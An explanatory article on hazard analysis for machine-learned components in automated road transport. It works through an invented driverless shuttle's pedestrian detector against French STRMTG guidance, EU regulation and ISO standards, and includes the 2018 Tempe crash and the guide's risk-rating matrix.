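# Hazard Analysis of AI Components and the Allocation of Safety Performance to Them

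## What is a hazard analysis, and what changes when part of the system is learned?

A hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways a technical system could hurt people. Engineers do it on paper, before the system carries anyone, and use the result to write requirements for the brakes, the sensors, the software, the road layout and the operating staff. In this analysis, risk means how often a harm occurs combined with how severe it is. The analyst has to consider both for every possible accident, and the requirements get stricter as the risk increases.

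In an invented example, a driverless shuttle runs along a fixed urban route that passes over a pedestrian crossing. A model trained on labelled images, called the detector, marks the pedestrians in each picture from a forward-facing camera, and the driving software brakes for whatever the detector marks. The makers of a real shuttle like this in France would probably follow STRMTG's *Guide technique relatif à la démonstration « GAME » pour les STRA* (2025). STRMTG is the French State's technical service for ski lifts and guided transport, and it also looks after automated road transport. "STRA" is the French abbreviation for an automated road transport system, which includes the vehicle, the roadside and remote equipment, the route, and the rules for operating and maintaining it all.

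### The vocabulary, on one shuttle

An **accident** is an unexpected event, or series of events, that ends in harm. For the shuttle, the main example is a collision with a pedestrian on the crossing. STRMTG's list of system-level accidents also includes falls inside the vehicle, overturning, electrocution, fire, and people trapped by doors or ramps.

A **hazardous situation** comes just before the accident. It is a state of the system that leads to an accident if certain outside conditions are also present. For example, the shuttle is in a hazardous situation when it keeps its speed towards a crossing that somebody is using. Whether anyone gets hurt then depends on things outside the shuttle, such as whether the pedestrian notices it and steps back. STRMTG's definition is a little wider and covers any situation in which people are exposed to a danger or could have been, so the analysis also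 includes cases where the crossing happened to be empty or the pedestrian narrowly escaped.

A **feared event** (*événement redouté*) is an event that can put the shuttle in that state, typically the malfunction of one function. Here the function is pedestrian detection, and the feared event is that the detector marks nobody when a pedestrian is present.

In the French guide, a malfunction is a wrong response of the system, caused by either a failure or a functional insufficiency. In a **failure**, a unit loses its ability to do what it was built to do, as when the camera breaks, a cable works loose or the computer stops. In a **functional insufficiency**, nothing has broken, but the response is wrong because the specification or the performance was not good enough for the situation. For example, a shuttle's camera delivers a sharp picture and its computer runs as it should, so a maintenance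 inspection would find no fault, but the detector does not mark a man who is crouching on the crossing to pick up his keys with the sun low behind him. The posture and the sun are triggering conditions, which are circumstances that cause the insufficiency to produce a wrong response.

The last term, **domain of use** (*domaine d'emploi*), means the routes, speeds, weather and traffic for which the system is approved. French law distinguishes it from the technical design domain, the conditions the manufacturer designed the system for before anyone chose a route. The domain of use must fit within the technical design domain and is tied to particular routes.

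In the French vocabulary, "malfunction" includes functional insufficiencies, which EU regulation treats separately. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), on automated driving systems, puts hazards from "malfunctioning behaviour" under functional safety and hazards from functional insufficiencies, such as false or missed detection, under operational safety. An English reader who applied the EU sense to a French analysis would leave out the case of the crouching man, which is the kind of error that matters most for a trained detector.

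### What the preliminary analysis is for, and when engineers do it

The preliminary analysis has to find the dangers while the design can still change. In STRMTG's method it consists of two analyses that run in opposite directions. The deductive analysis starts from each accident and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. The inductive analysis starts from each function of the system, supposes that the function malfunctions, and works forward to the consequences. Analysts need both because each has a blind side. Roadworks that hide a pedestrian are not a malfunction of anything, so a search that begins with functions can pass them by. A search that begins with accidents can overlook an odd malfunction whose consequences nobody had thought of. STRMTG therefore asks that any risk found in one analysis be examined in the other as well, and that the project keep a trace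 of the whole, for example in a register of hazardous situations. (Both analyses take the form of long tables.)

The timing of both analyses follows three safety files, which an accredited independent body assesses before the service can open. Engineers first carry out the analyses for the design file of the technical system. At that stage there may be no specific street, only a generic shuttle and a known design domain, so the analyst can write only that a pedestrian may be on any crossing. The analyses produce requirements on the design, plus conditions that the manufacturer passes on to whoever will later choose the route and run the service. The preliminary and final safety files cover a real route, and for these the analysts complete both analyses with the route's features, such as a school gate, a bend just before the crossing, or a street that points straight into the evening sun.

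The analysis also becomes more detailed as the architecture becomes known, which matters particularly for a learned component. In the early tables, "detect objects" is a function with no hardware assigned to it. An analyst can ask what happens if it delivers nothing and say how serious that would be, but not why it would happen. Once the designers have chosen, say, one camera and one trained model, or a camera model with a laser scanner beside it, the engineers can turn the function's requirements into requirements for its sub-functions, and then for equipment and components. The detector gets its own requirement only at this stage. Engineers have to do the inductive analysis before they divide up any numerical target, because they first need a list of the functions and their malfunctions.

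Other industries follow the same order but use different names for the steps. Hussain, Caritey and Barbosa, in *State of the Art Risk Assessment and Certification for AI*, describe a rail process with five phases. The second phase, straight after the system is defined, is a preliminary analysis. The last phase, in which engineers show compliance, includes a study of how individual elements can fail and with what effects. In aviation, a functional hazard analysis comes first and system safety assessments follow.

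The French names do not match English usage, even when translated literally. STRMTG calls the deductive analysis *analyse préliminaire des dangers* (APD, "preliminary hazard analysis") and the inductive one *analyse préliminaire des risques* (APR, "preliminary risk analysis"). Hussain and colleagues use the two English names interchangeably for one step, which can be deductive or inductive. They also apply the term "inductive" to an approach that starts from the serious dangers of rail travel and looks for their causes, which STRMTG calls deductive. With any document in this field, it is safer to check whether the reasoning runs from accident to cause or from malfunction to consequence than to rely on the title.

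### What learning changes

In conventional software people write the rules. An engineer decides that the shuttle must brake when an obstacle is closer than some distance, a programmer codes the rule, and a third person compares the code with the rule. EPSF, the French rail safety authority, sets out in *Intelligence artificielle* (2023) why this check carries so much weight: if the rules are complete, correctly coded and correctly executed, the result will be the expected one. (The paper is a first position, and EPSF states in it that it has no expertise of its own in machine learning. On this point it needs none.)

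The inference does not hold for a trained model. The program still consists of rules, but these combine the input with parameters, often a very large number of them, whose values come from training, not from an engineer. In supervised learning, the usual kind for recognising images, every picture in the training set has a label with the right answer. For each picture, the training algorithm runs the model, compares the output with the label, and adjusts the parameters if the two differ. The resulting values work well on those pictures and, one hopes, on others like them.

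Suppose a checker goes through the detector's code line by line and finds every operation in order. This shows that the computer applies the parameters properly, but not that the parameters are right, and the detector still misses the crouching man. EPSF argues that the makers must also demonstrate that the training was done properly and arrived at good values. Much of the evidence therefore has to come from the data rather than the program. If the training set holds few people in wheelchairs, or few pictures taken at dusk, the gap may carry over to the detector with no sign of it in the code.

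Functional insufficiencies also occur in systems without learned components. Conventional software can follow a bad specification exactly, and an emergency brake with a badly chosen threshold has a functional insufficiency although nobody trained it. The car industry already had a name for the problem, safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which the French guide borrows. But an engineer can read a threshold, work out which obstacles it excludes, and change it. Nobody wrote down what the detector counts as a pedestrian, so the engineer has no text to compare its behaviour with and no line to correct. A hazard analysis of the shuttle can still list "pedestrian present, none marked" as a feared event, as it would for a conventional sensor, but it is harder to identify the causes and determine how often they occur.

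The analysis can allow for some model errors, however. EPSF requires that a model taking part directly in a safety action not contribute to the hazardous situation more often than a given frequency. The demonstration covers the whole system rather than the model alone, so a shuttle that slows down before every crossing can use a weaker detector than one that does not.

### Who demands the analysis

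Article R. 3152-2 of the French transport code requires an automated road transport system to be *globalement au moins équivalent* (GAME), or "globally at least equivalent", in safety. Its overall level of safety for users, staff and third parties must be at least that of existing systems with a comparable service, given the state of the art, past experience and reasonably foreseeable traffic on the route. Where no comparable system exists, the makers may establish the level of safety through a specific study instead.

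STRMTG's *Guide d’application relatif au principe GAME pour les STRA* (2025) explains both "globally" and "equivalent". "Globally" means that a safety gain elsewhere, or an operating rule, may make up for a weakness in one part if the makers justify it. They may not count the accidents avoided because people take the shuttle instead of driving. "Equivalent" means that safety must not fall below the level of the older system, and the comparison must also account for what engineers have learned since.

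There are three ways to show equivalence, and a project can combine them hazard by hazard:

- comply with a regulation or a recognised technical standard, which has priority where one exists;
- compare the system with a reference system that has at least two years of satisfactory operation behind it;
- carry out a detailed risk analysis, with the deductive and inductive work described above.

A shuttle whose safety depends on a new trained detector will usually need the third route, which STRMTG reserves for, among other things, innovations without an accepted reference. Following the guides gives a presumption of conformity, but they are not law, and a project may use another method if the accredited body assesses it.

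Approval of the vehicle is necessary but not sufficient, because it does not cover the route, the remote supervisors or the maintenance rules. Each route also needs its own safety analysis, because traffic, speeds and street layout differ from place to place. Even when a modification affects only one component, the makers have to show equivalence for the complete system or show that the change does not alter the safety assessment. On a plain reading, retraining the detector on new images is such a modification, even if the code is unchanged.

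The vehicle approval rests on Regulation 2022/1426. It requires manufacturers to document how the driving system will avoid or mitigate hazards, with an analysis that runs both top-down, from possible hazard to design, and bottom-up, from design to possible hazard. Its risk standard is also comparative, since a risk is unreasonable if it is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service. Vehicles approved this way have been subject to a small-series limit of 1,500 registrations per type and year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted that limit only for automated valet parking, so it still applies to the shuttle.

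Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, argues that the scenario tests in this regulation assess the behaviour of the whole system, not the mechanisms of particular components, and that the approval never resolves the uncertainty but carries it into monitoring on the road. That seems a fair account of the tests, but the bottom-up analysis does examine the design, and it is the natural place in the approval file for a detector to have its own entry. In June 2026 a UN forum also adopted the first global regulations for automated driving, which require audited safety management and a demonstration that the system poses no unreasonable risk (WAM, *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

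For rail, the corresponding text is EU Regulation 402/2013, which sets out a common method for assessing risk. Its three grounds for accepting a risk are nearly the same as the French ones: established rules, a similar system with a good record, or an explicit estimate of the risk. EPSF observes that new technology tends to lead projects to use the explicit estimate. In October 2023, it found no requirements on machine learning in either the European interoperability specifications or the French national rules.

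The EU's AI Act lists vehicles in Section B of its Annex I, together with trains and aircraft. Only a handful of the Act's articles apply to AI in Section B products, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems affect the shuttle's maker only indirectly, because the Commission has to take them into account when it writes future vehicle rules. Under an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, those requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products, according to Hunton's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* ties the later date to Section A, which does not include vehicles.

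### PRISSMA

STRMTG intends its lists of functions and accidents to apply whatever technology a shuttle uses, so they remain useful as technology changes, but they don't settle what to do with a trained model. PRISSMA (in English, roughly, "research and investment platform for the safety and security of autonomous mobility"), a French research project, took up that question between April 2021 and April 2024. It was the automated-mobility sector's response to a national challenge on making AI-based systems secure, reliable and certifiable, in partnership with the ministry for ecological transition. It aimed to identify the safety and security objectives for mobility systems that contain AI, then develop a complete process for validating them before commercial service. Airbus Protect and the testing laboratory LNE wrote parts of its risk work, and Pierre Jouve, who drafted both STRMTG guides,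 co-wrote its final white paper, *Evaluer et homologuer des systèmes de mobilité automatisés et autonomes* (Arbaretier, Bohn and colleagues, 2024).

The white paper by Arbaretier and colleagues narrows the problem with two assumptions. The first is that training ends before the evaluation begins and the model does not change in service, which excludes systems that keep learning on the road. The second is that the model is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output. If the detector misses the crouching man in one picture, it will miss him in that picture every time. Chance enters through who crosses the street, in what posture and in what light. The rate at which the detector misses people therefore always applies to a particular domain of use, and using a rate measured in one town for another requires an argument that it applies there.

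## How does an error in a learned component become an accident?

A wrong output from the detector does not injure anyone by itself. Something usually went wrong long before it, in a training set or a requirements document, and more has to happen after it before the shuttle hits a pedestrian. Engineers describe the sequence as a causal chain. For the man crouching on the crossing, the chain has six links:

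1. Root cause: the training set contains hardly any pictures of people crouching.
2. Triggering condition: a man crouches on the crossing with the sun low behind him.
3. Wrong output: the detector marks nobody in the pictures that show him.
4. Malfunction of the function: pedestrian detection as a whole treats the crossing as empty. This is the feared event.
5. Hazardous situation: the shuttle keeps its speed towards a crossing that he is using.
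6. Accident: he does not get out of the way, and the shuttle hits him.

The car industry gets this model from two documents of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), the standard on the safety of the intended functionality, covers everything from the triggering condition onwards. A triggering condition activates a functional insufficiency in some element of the vehicle. The element then produces an "output insufficiency", which leads to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle, alone or together with wrong outputs from other elements. Harm follows only if the surroundings allow it and nobody involved gains control of the situation in time.

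The second document, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually cited as ISO/PAS 8800, extends the chain of events back to causes inside the AI. It leaves hazard and risk analysis to the vehicle-level standards, so engineers need those as well. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) rates ISO/PAS 8800 the most comprehensive guidance on risks specific to machine learning, but concludes that the existing standards do not fully cover the limitations of neural networks. ISO already lists the document for revision.

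*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) objects that the definitions in ISO 21448 are circular. The standard explains hazardous behaviour in terms of hazards, triggering conditions and functional insufficiencies, but defines each of these in terms of hazardous behaviour. The wording is circular, so the definitions alone cannot settle whether braking half a second late is hazardous, and the project has to decide. It can do this with an acceptance criterion, which under ISO 21448 may include physical parameters that mark where hazardous behaviour begins. For example, the shuttle's engineers could set the distance from a pedestrian at which the shuttle must have stopped.

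On a shuttle with one camera and no further checks, a wrong output from the detector is also a malfunction of the function. ISO calls the detector's weakness in this case a single-point functional insufficiency. If a laser scanner also watches the crossing, the weakness becomes a multiple-point one, and the shuttle drives on only if the scanner misses the man too. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, similarly defines a safety-related failure as a wrong model output that later processing does not compensate for well enough to prevent an unsafe action. This processing might be a redundant calculation, a plausibility check, or a filter that rejects images unlike those seen in training. An analysis of the detector therefore has to include the other sensors and later processing that could compensate for its errors.

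### Root causes

*Navigating AI Safety with ISO 8800* (Mickle and Nelson, 2025), a webinar for requirements engineers, gives three classes of cause for a model's functional insufficiencies under ISO/PAS 8800: the data, the design (including how the developers optimised the parameters), and the specified requirements. ISO/PAS 8800 also covers ordinary faults, namely systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements, and deals with them by adapting ISO 26262, the older functional safety standard for cars.

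Data problems are the most familiar class. They include gaps in the training set, which EPSF lists as an error source, and labelling mistakes. Suppose the people who labelled the shuttle's pictures drew no box around anyone bent double or half hidden by a parked car. Training would then have made the model less likely to mark such people. Collecting more pictures would not help if they were labelled the same way.

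Two more sources of error on EPSF's list concern design. The chosen type of model may be unable to represent the true boundary between two classes, such as railway signals that show "clear" and those that do not, in EPSF's example. Or the model may be able to represent the boundary, but training stops at a local minimum, where any small change to the parameters would make the model worse even though better values exist elsewhere.

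EPSF's list has no entry for specification. This is understandable for railway signals, because a rulebook defines what "clear" looks like, but no rulebook does this for pedestrians. Burton points out that a requirement such as "detect a pedestrian in the road" is superficial until somebody defines which characteristics make a pedestrian, how far away and how hidden a pedestrian the system must detect, and how many consecutive errors it can tolerate. If the requirement doesn't say whether a child on a scooter is a pedestrian, the people who collect and label the pictures will decide, perhaps without noticing.

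The classes also overlap. UL, a certification company, gives the example of a specification that omits a type of animal. The training set then contains no pictures of that animal, and the model misses it or mistakes it for something else when it appears on the road. An engineer who records the cause as "data" will add pictures of the animal, but it seems more useful to trace the gap to the specification and check what else it omits.

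Hardware can corrupt the calculation, as with any software. EPSF wants makers to run the validation tests on the hardware configuration used in the vehicle in service, but allows them to train the model on a different one. A root cause can also appear years after approval. EPSF mentions ageing sensors, a change in the tint of the windscreen in front of a camera, and new housings for railway signals. The model's parameters have not changed since it passed the tests, but they no longer suit the images it receives.

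### Triggering conditions

An insufficiency can stay hidden for a long time before a triggering condition exposes it. In an example from ISO 21448, a car on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The insufficiency is the system's poor classification, and the triggering condition is whatever made this sign look like a vehicle. Several triggering conditions can also build up gradually.

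*STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) sorts the conditions of a scenario by whether they change what the sensors receive and whether they affect how wrong behaviour leads to harm. For example, an obstacle's colour affects only the camera image, road friction affects only the collision, and the obstacle's presence affects both. Only conditions that change the sensor input can trigger a wrong output, and not all of them do.

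Rain on the shuttle's route would blur the camera image, making the shuttle more likely to fail to detect a pedestrian, and would also lengthen its braking distance. An analyst who multiplied the average chance of an undetected pedestrian by the average chance of a slippery road, as though the two were unrelated, would therefore underestimate the risk.

PRISSMA took its procedure for finding such conditions from a draft of ISO 21448. *Tests and Audit Requirements*, the project's deliverable 1.5, by Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues, begins with a mission close to that of the invented shuttle. An automated shuttle drives in town, including on narrow roads, in light and heavy traffic, by day and night and in all weather. Its top speed is 50 km/h (the deliverable also gives 70 in brackets), though demonstrations are expected to be slower, for example 20 km/h on an open road. In the project's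 Paris2Connect demonstration, the mission included pedestrian crossings and intersections but excluded roundabouts and work zones.

The team then uses known triggering conditions to look for new insufficiencies, and known insufficiencies to look for new triggering conditions. It consolidates the results into one list and evaluates the scenarios again with the new conditions included. If the system's response is unacceptable, the designers have to improve it and repeat the whole process.

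Régnier and colleagues present this as a method, without a worked list for the shuttle, but it is easy to try on the crossing. Low sun is a known triggering condition for the detector. It might also wash out the white stripes by which the shuttle recognises that there is a crossing at all, which would be an insufficiency in a different function. In the other direction, the known weakness with crouching people suggests someone who has fallen, a child tying a shoelace, or a person in a wheelchair. The search spreads outward from what the team already knows, so it can miss a weakness unrelated to anything on the list. (Methods that look inside the model or its training process come at the problem from another side.)

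Two details of the deliverable need care when the system is a driverless shuttle with a trained model. The deliverable's functional insufficiencies include performance limitations "of sensors", which, read literally, would exclude a weak model that receives perfect camera images. ISO's published definition covers limits in the technical capability of any relevant element, and its braking example allows for misclassification by an algorithm. The deliverable also counts a risk as mitigated if the scenario leads to no harm or if every driver can control it, but the shuttle has no driver. Czarnecki and Kuwajima include the reactions of other people involved, such as a driver in front who pulls away, but on the crossing this would mean relying on the pedestrian to get out of the way.

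### What each kind of wrong output does to the shuttle

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, applies the specification to a stop-sign detector and considers four errors: missing a sign, reporting one that isn't there, misclassifying a sign and putting it in the wrong place. Each error can create a hazard. For the shuttle, the table also needs entries for late outputs, unstable tracking and misplaced confidence. The table is for a detector that outputs a class, a position and a confidence score for each mark.

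| Wrong output | What the shuttle does | Usually harmless when | Dangerous when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed object: no mark for a pedestrian | Keeps its speed | The pedestrian is walking away on the pavement | The pedestrian is on the crossing |
| False object: a mark where nobody is | Brakes for nothing | The street is empty and all passengers are seated | A passenger is standing, or a car follows closely |
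| Wrong class: a pedestrian marked as a post | Expects the "post" to stay where it is | The person is already in its path, so it brakes anyway | The person is at the kerb, about to step out |
| Wrong position: the mark is a metre or two off | Brakes too late, or for somebody out of its way | The mark is still within the shuttle's path | The mark is on the pavement and the person is in the lane |
| Late output | Starts to brake late | The pedestrian is far ahead | The pedestrian steps out close by |
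| Unstable tracking: the mark comes and goes | Brakes and releases, or loses the direction of movement | The gaps are short and early in the approach | The gaps use up the braking distance |
| Misplaced confidence: the score does not match the chance of being right | Acts on a wrong mark or discards a right one | Another sensor corrects the result | The score causes the software to overrule that sensor |

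False detections tend to get less attention than they deserve. Hawkins notes that a vehicle stopping for no reason raises the chance of a rear-end collision and can provoke sudden overtaking. Standing passengers in a shuttle may also fall, and STRMTG's accident list includes falls inside the vehicle. Because of these risks, a developer cannot simply make the detector mark everything that might be a person.

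The harm a misclassification causes depends on how the vehicle responds to the predicted class. EPSF imagines a train whose model classifies what lies ahead as no obstacle, human, animal, tree, rock or smoke. The train applies emergency braking for a human, an animal, a tree or a rock, so misclassifying a human as a tree doesn't change its response. For smoke, it accelerates to the maximum permitted speed, because a fire beside the track could spread to a stopped train. Misclassifying a human as smoke would therefore be far more dangerous, although both mistakes count equally in a tally of classification errors. EPSF concludes that the safety demonstration needs the accuracy of two particular outputs, "no obstacle" and "smoke".

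The effect of a position error also depends on where it occurs. Hawkins describes a sign that applies only to vehicles leaving a motorway. If the detector places it over the main carriageway, a car that should continue may brake abruptly. The example requirement is that the detector locate stop signs to within 1.2 metres of their true position. On the shuttle's route, an error of that size along the length of a wide crossing might change nothing, but across the kerb line it can make someone waiting at the kerb appear to be in the road, or the reverse.

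EPSF counts an output as accurate only if it is correct and arrives in time to be used. In half a second, a shuttle covers about 2.8 metres at 20 km/h and nearly 7 metres at 50 km/h, so a delay that is tolerable on a slow street may not be tolerable on a faster one.

Unstable tracking is harder to describe because no single picture shows it. Czarnecki and Kuwajima argue that ISO 21448 lacks the concepts to describe it, so they add the "hazardous error pattern", which describes how errors must follow one another over time to cause hazardous behaviour. A miss in one picture may briefly interrupt the braking, and the vehicle can compensate by braking harder afterwards. If the misses continue during the approach, eventually no braking will be enough.

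Ten pictures taken within a second show the same pedestrian in the same posture against the same sun, so a detector that misses him in the first will quite likely miss him in the others. The average miss rate is therefore a poor guide to the frequency of the long runs of misses that cause collisions. Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian in one picture out of a hundred. Ten misses in a row would have a probability of 0.01¹⁰, or 1 in 10²⁰, if the misses were independent, but correlation between them can make such a run far more likely.

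The pattern of misses that a requirement limits also matters. Mickle and Nelson give an example requirement that limits misses of a nearby pedestrian in two consecutive images. This is better than counting single misses, but a detector that missed the pedestrian in every second image would never violate it. Czarnecki and Kuwajima suggest measuring the total time without detection during an approach, whether in one stretch or several, which would catch that case.

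Some instability arises downstream of the detector. In Hawkins' example, a database collects the detections and tracks each object over time. Its capacity is finite, so it has to merge and discard entries, and it could drop a pedestrian whom the detector had marked correctly. The shuttle would then behave as if the detector had missed him.

Misplaced confidence is an error in the score attached to a mark. Under Burton's condition, about 80% of all detections with a score of 0.8 should be correct. If the real share is 50%, the driving software will act on marks that it should check. If it is 99%, the software may discard correct ones. Either error can disable a later defence, for example when the software uses the laser scanner only if the camera's score is low.

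### The component's role

So far the detector has supplied information, and conventional software has decided what to do with it. EPSF distinguishes this role from two others, in which a model makes the safety decision itself or informs a person who makes it.

When the learned component has the supplying role, the analyst can trace its error through a known rule. If the detector fails to mark a person, the shuttle does not brake, because the rule calls for braking only when there is a mark. EPSF takes the accuracy of the model's output and combines it with the other data the decision uses, such as data from a second sensor.

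If one model turned camera pictures directly into braking commands, it would give the analyst no perception output to compare with the scene, so the analyst would have to judge the braking decision itself. Czarnecki and Kuwajima explain that this is difficult because planning has no ground truth. Perception does, since a pedestrian either is or is not on the crossing, but one can only assess the quality of a planned action or how far it departs from a desired policy. EPSF leaves this use of a model for further study and works out its conditions only for perception.

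Even in the advising role, which looks the safest because a human can catch the model's mistakes, a hazard that the model overlooks can go unnoticed. EPSF's example is a system that examines rails for developing cracks and proposes maintenance. EPSF assumes that the person can check the information independently, and it asks for training, outputs the person can understand, and reminders that even a good system is fallible. These measures help when the model reports a crack that does not exist. When the model overlooks a real crack, the person has no report to question, and EPSF accepts that they cannot exercise critical judgement in that case.

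Suppose the shuttle's detector only alerted a remote supervisor, who then decided whether to stop. The supervisor could check the video and dismiss a false alarm. But a missed pedestrian would trigger no alarm, and the chain of events would continue as if there were no supervisor, unless the supervisor was already watching that crossing. Adding a supervisor who responds to alerts therefore gives little reason to relax the model's requirement for missed objects. A supervisor who has to watch continuously is a separate defence, which can also fail.

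### The Tempe crash of 2018

Both defences failed on the night of 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car with an automated driving system still in development struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any pedestrian crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the events in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

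The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 metres away and travelling at about 71 km/h. The system then switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, as "other" and as a bicycle, but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It treated her sometimes as a stationary object and sometimes as traffic moving along the neighbouring lane.

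The system established only 1.2 seconds before the impact that she was in the car's path and that a collision was coming. It then waited one second, because Uber had built in a delay to avoid braking violently for false alarms. Uber had also disabled the car's factory emergency braking while its own system was driving. The operator behind the wheel, whose job was to watch the road and intervene, had been looking at a phone and braked only after the impact.

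An important root cause in the chain was in the specification, because the design did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a marked crossing. The triggering condition was a woman walking a bicycle across the road away from one. The wrong outputs were an unstable classification and a wrong predicted path. The function that should have recognised the danger did so too late, and the car continued towards her without slowing. The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors.

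A hazard analysis with a single entry for "pedestrian not detected" would not have covered this sequence, because the system had registered an object there for more than five seconds. Two links in the sequence were also hand-written rules, one that discarded her earlier positions and one that delayed braking. The delay, a precaution against false detections, used up most of the time in which braking could still have reduced the force of the collision.

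## How are the two hazard analyses carried out and written down?

Analysts record the two analyses in separate tables, with one row per scenario. Each row includes the scene, cause, rating and requirements, because an entry such as "pedestrian not detected" isn't useful without them. STRMTG's templates for the tables are illustrative, so a project can arrange the columns differently. Both tables include the hazardous situation, which analysts reach by working back from an accident in the deductive table and forward from a function in the inductive one. Neither table covers cyberattacks, for which there is a separate guide.

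### The deductive table

The first columns hold an accident from STRMTG's list, which has seven types. Collision is type 1, and a collision with a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist, is number 1.1. The next columns give the kind of road section, the movements of everyone involved, and any other context, with a sketch if it helps. The analyst then sums up the hazardous situation in a sentence and names the people exposed to it.

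The second part of the row names the component that may contribute, the type of cause and the cause itself. The guide has a checklist of fifteen types, including ignored operating rules, obstacles that block the view, electronic failures, functional insufficiencies and dangerous behaviour by passengers. The analyst rates the risk and chooses how the project will deal with it. Sometimes one standard from another field covers the hazard by itself. For example, a braking standard for trams may be enough for the risk that standing passengers fall when the vehicle brakes. Otherwise the project needs its own explicit analysis, with a numerical target if there are good accident data. The last part of the row lists the safety requirements and rates the risk again with them in place.

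Low sun fits two entries on the checklist. The first is functional insufficiency, for which the guide's example is an object that the system misclassifies. The second is a route or component characteristic that does not suit the intended use, and one of the guide's examples is a sensor that performs worse when the light changes. The first entry leads to a safety analysis of the component and the second to an analysis of the route. The shuttle needs both analyses, so the analyst should record both entries.

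STRMTG's sample row involves a pedestrian crossing. A construction machine hides a pedestrian, so the vehicle detects the person late, and a road surface deformed by the works lengthens the braking distance. No part of the vehicle has failed. The requirements in the row include lower speed near roadworks, rules for how contractors set up their sites along the route, a daily check of the route before the first run, and a limit on how deformed the surface may be. Most of these are tasks for people who don't work on the vehicle's software.

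### The inductive table

This table starts from a breakdown of the whole system into functions. STRMTG's breakdown has nine main functions and up to four levels. Function 1 defines, follows and controls the vehicle's path. Within it, function 1.1.1.1 detects objects on or near that path, 1.1.1.2 identifies them, and 1.1.1.3 predicts what they will do. The shuttle's detector finds and labels pedestrians in one operation, so a single weakness in the model can cause both 1.1.1.1 and 1.1.1.2 to malfunction.

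For each function, the analyst lists the ways it can malfunction, through failure or functional insufficiency, with one row for each. The row also includes the hazardous situation, the scene, the possible accident and the people exposed, and two more columns cover effects other than an accident. The guide's example is the function that prevents the doors from opening at the wrong moment. A passenger may fall out if it wrongly allows them to open, and passengers may be unable to leave in an emergency if it wrongly keeps them shut.

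The last part contains the initial rating and the chosen approach, as in the deductive table, and adds two columns. One gives the share of the accident target that this malfunction of this function is allowed to use up. The other gives the required integrity level, which determines how rigorously engineers must guard a unit against failures. The worked examples in the guide also name a safe state, such as a vehicle stopped before the intersection.

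### Severity, exposure and avoidability

Severity (G, for *gravité*) is the harm the accident would cause. Exposure (E) is how often the vehicle is in the traffic situation required for the accident. Avoidability (Ev) is the ability of the people involved to prevent the accident by reacting in time, and a higher class means this is harder. STRMTG derived the three scales from ISO 26262. Engineers use the factors in the table later, when they divide up a numerical target.

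| Class | Severity (G) | Exposure (E) | Avoidability (Ev) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Damage to property only | Not defined | Avoidable in general (factor 0) |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very unlikely, or less than once a year for most vehicles (0.001) | People avoid it more than 99 times in 100 (0.01) |
| 2 | Serious injuries, survival probable | Under 1% of running time, or a few times a year (0.01) | 90 to 99 times in 100 (0.1) |
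| 3 | Death, or injuries with uncertain survival | 1 to 10% of running time, or once a month or more (0.1) | Fewer than 90 times in 100 (1) |
| 4 | – | Over 10% of running time, or almost every trip (1) | – |

The analyst has to rate the worst reasonably foreseeable case. G3 covers one death as well as many, but scenes that could kill a large number of people, probably more than ten, get an extra mark and a separate analysis. One example is a collision with a tram where two tram lines run side by side.

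ISO 26262 uses "controllability" where the French guide uses avoidability, and controllability depends mainly on the driver. With a driverless shuttle, only the pedestrian, the drivers of other vehicles, a remote supervisor and, in some cases, the passengers can act to avoid harm. An analyst who copied a controllability class from a car project would therefore probably underestimate the shuttle's risk.

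Exposure needs the most care when the component is a trained model. It is based on the idea that two independent events must coincide. If the shuttle's camera breaks, the self-checks should stop the vehicle within a short time, and an accident happens only if somebody is on the crossing during that time. The detector's weakness at low sun, however, is present on every trip until somebody corrects it. STRMTG requires class E4 when a hazardous situation has no time limit, because the coincidence will eventually occur, and it names functional insufficiencies as a case where this may apply.

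The guide applies the same reasoning to a vehicle that is not suited to fog. The analyst may not reduce the exposure rating just because fog is rare, since the fog is what makes the situation hazardous. By analogy, the shuttle's analyst should not choose E2 or E3 just because the sun is seldom low. That rarity already affects how often the detector misses somebody, so counting it again under exposure would understate the risk.

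All the ratings are for one vehicle. STRMTG leaves out the size of the fleet and the number of similar crossings because a user is in only one place at a time. This works well for a broken camera, which affects one shuttle, but a weakness in the detector affects every shuttle with the same model on the same sunny evening. The ratings cannot reflect this, so it belongs in the accompanying comment.

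### The example risk matrix

The guide includes an example matrix that turns the three ratings into a verdict. Each cell below gives the verdicts for Ev0, Ev1, Ev2 and Ev3, in that order (A = acceptable, T = tolerable, U = unacceptable). The original also has rows for property damage.

| Exposure | G1 | G2 | G3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | A A A T | A A T T | A T T U |
| E1 | A A T T | A T T U | A T U U |
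| E2 | A T T U | A T U U | T U U U |
| E3 | A T U U | T U U U | T U U U |
| E4 | T U U U | T U U U | U U U U |

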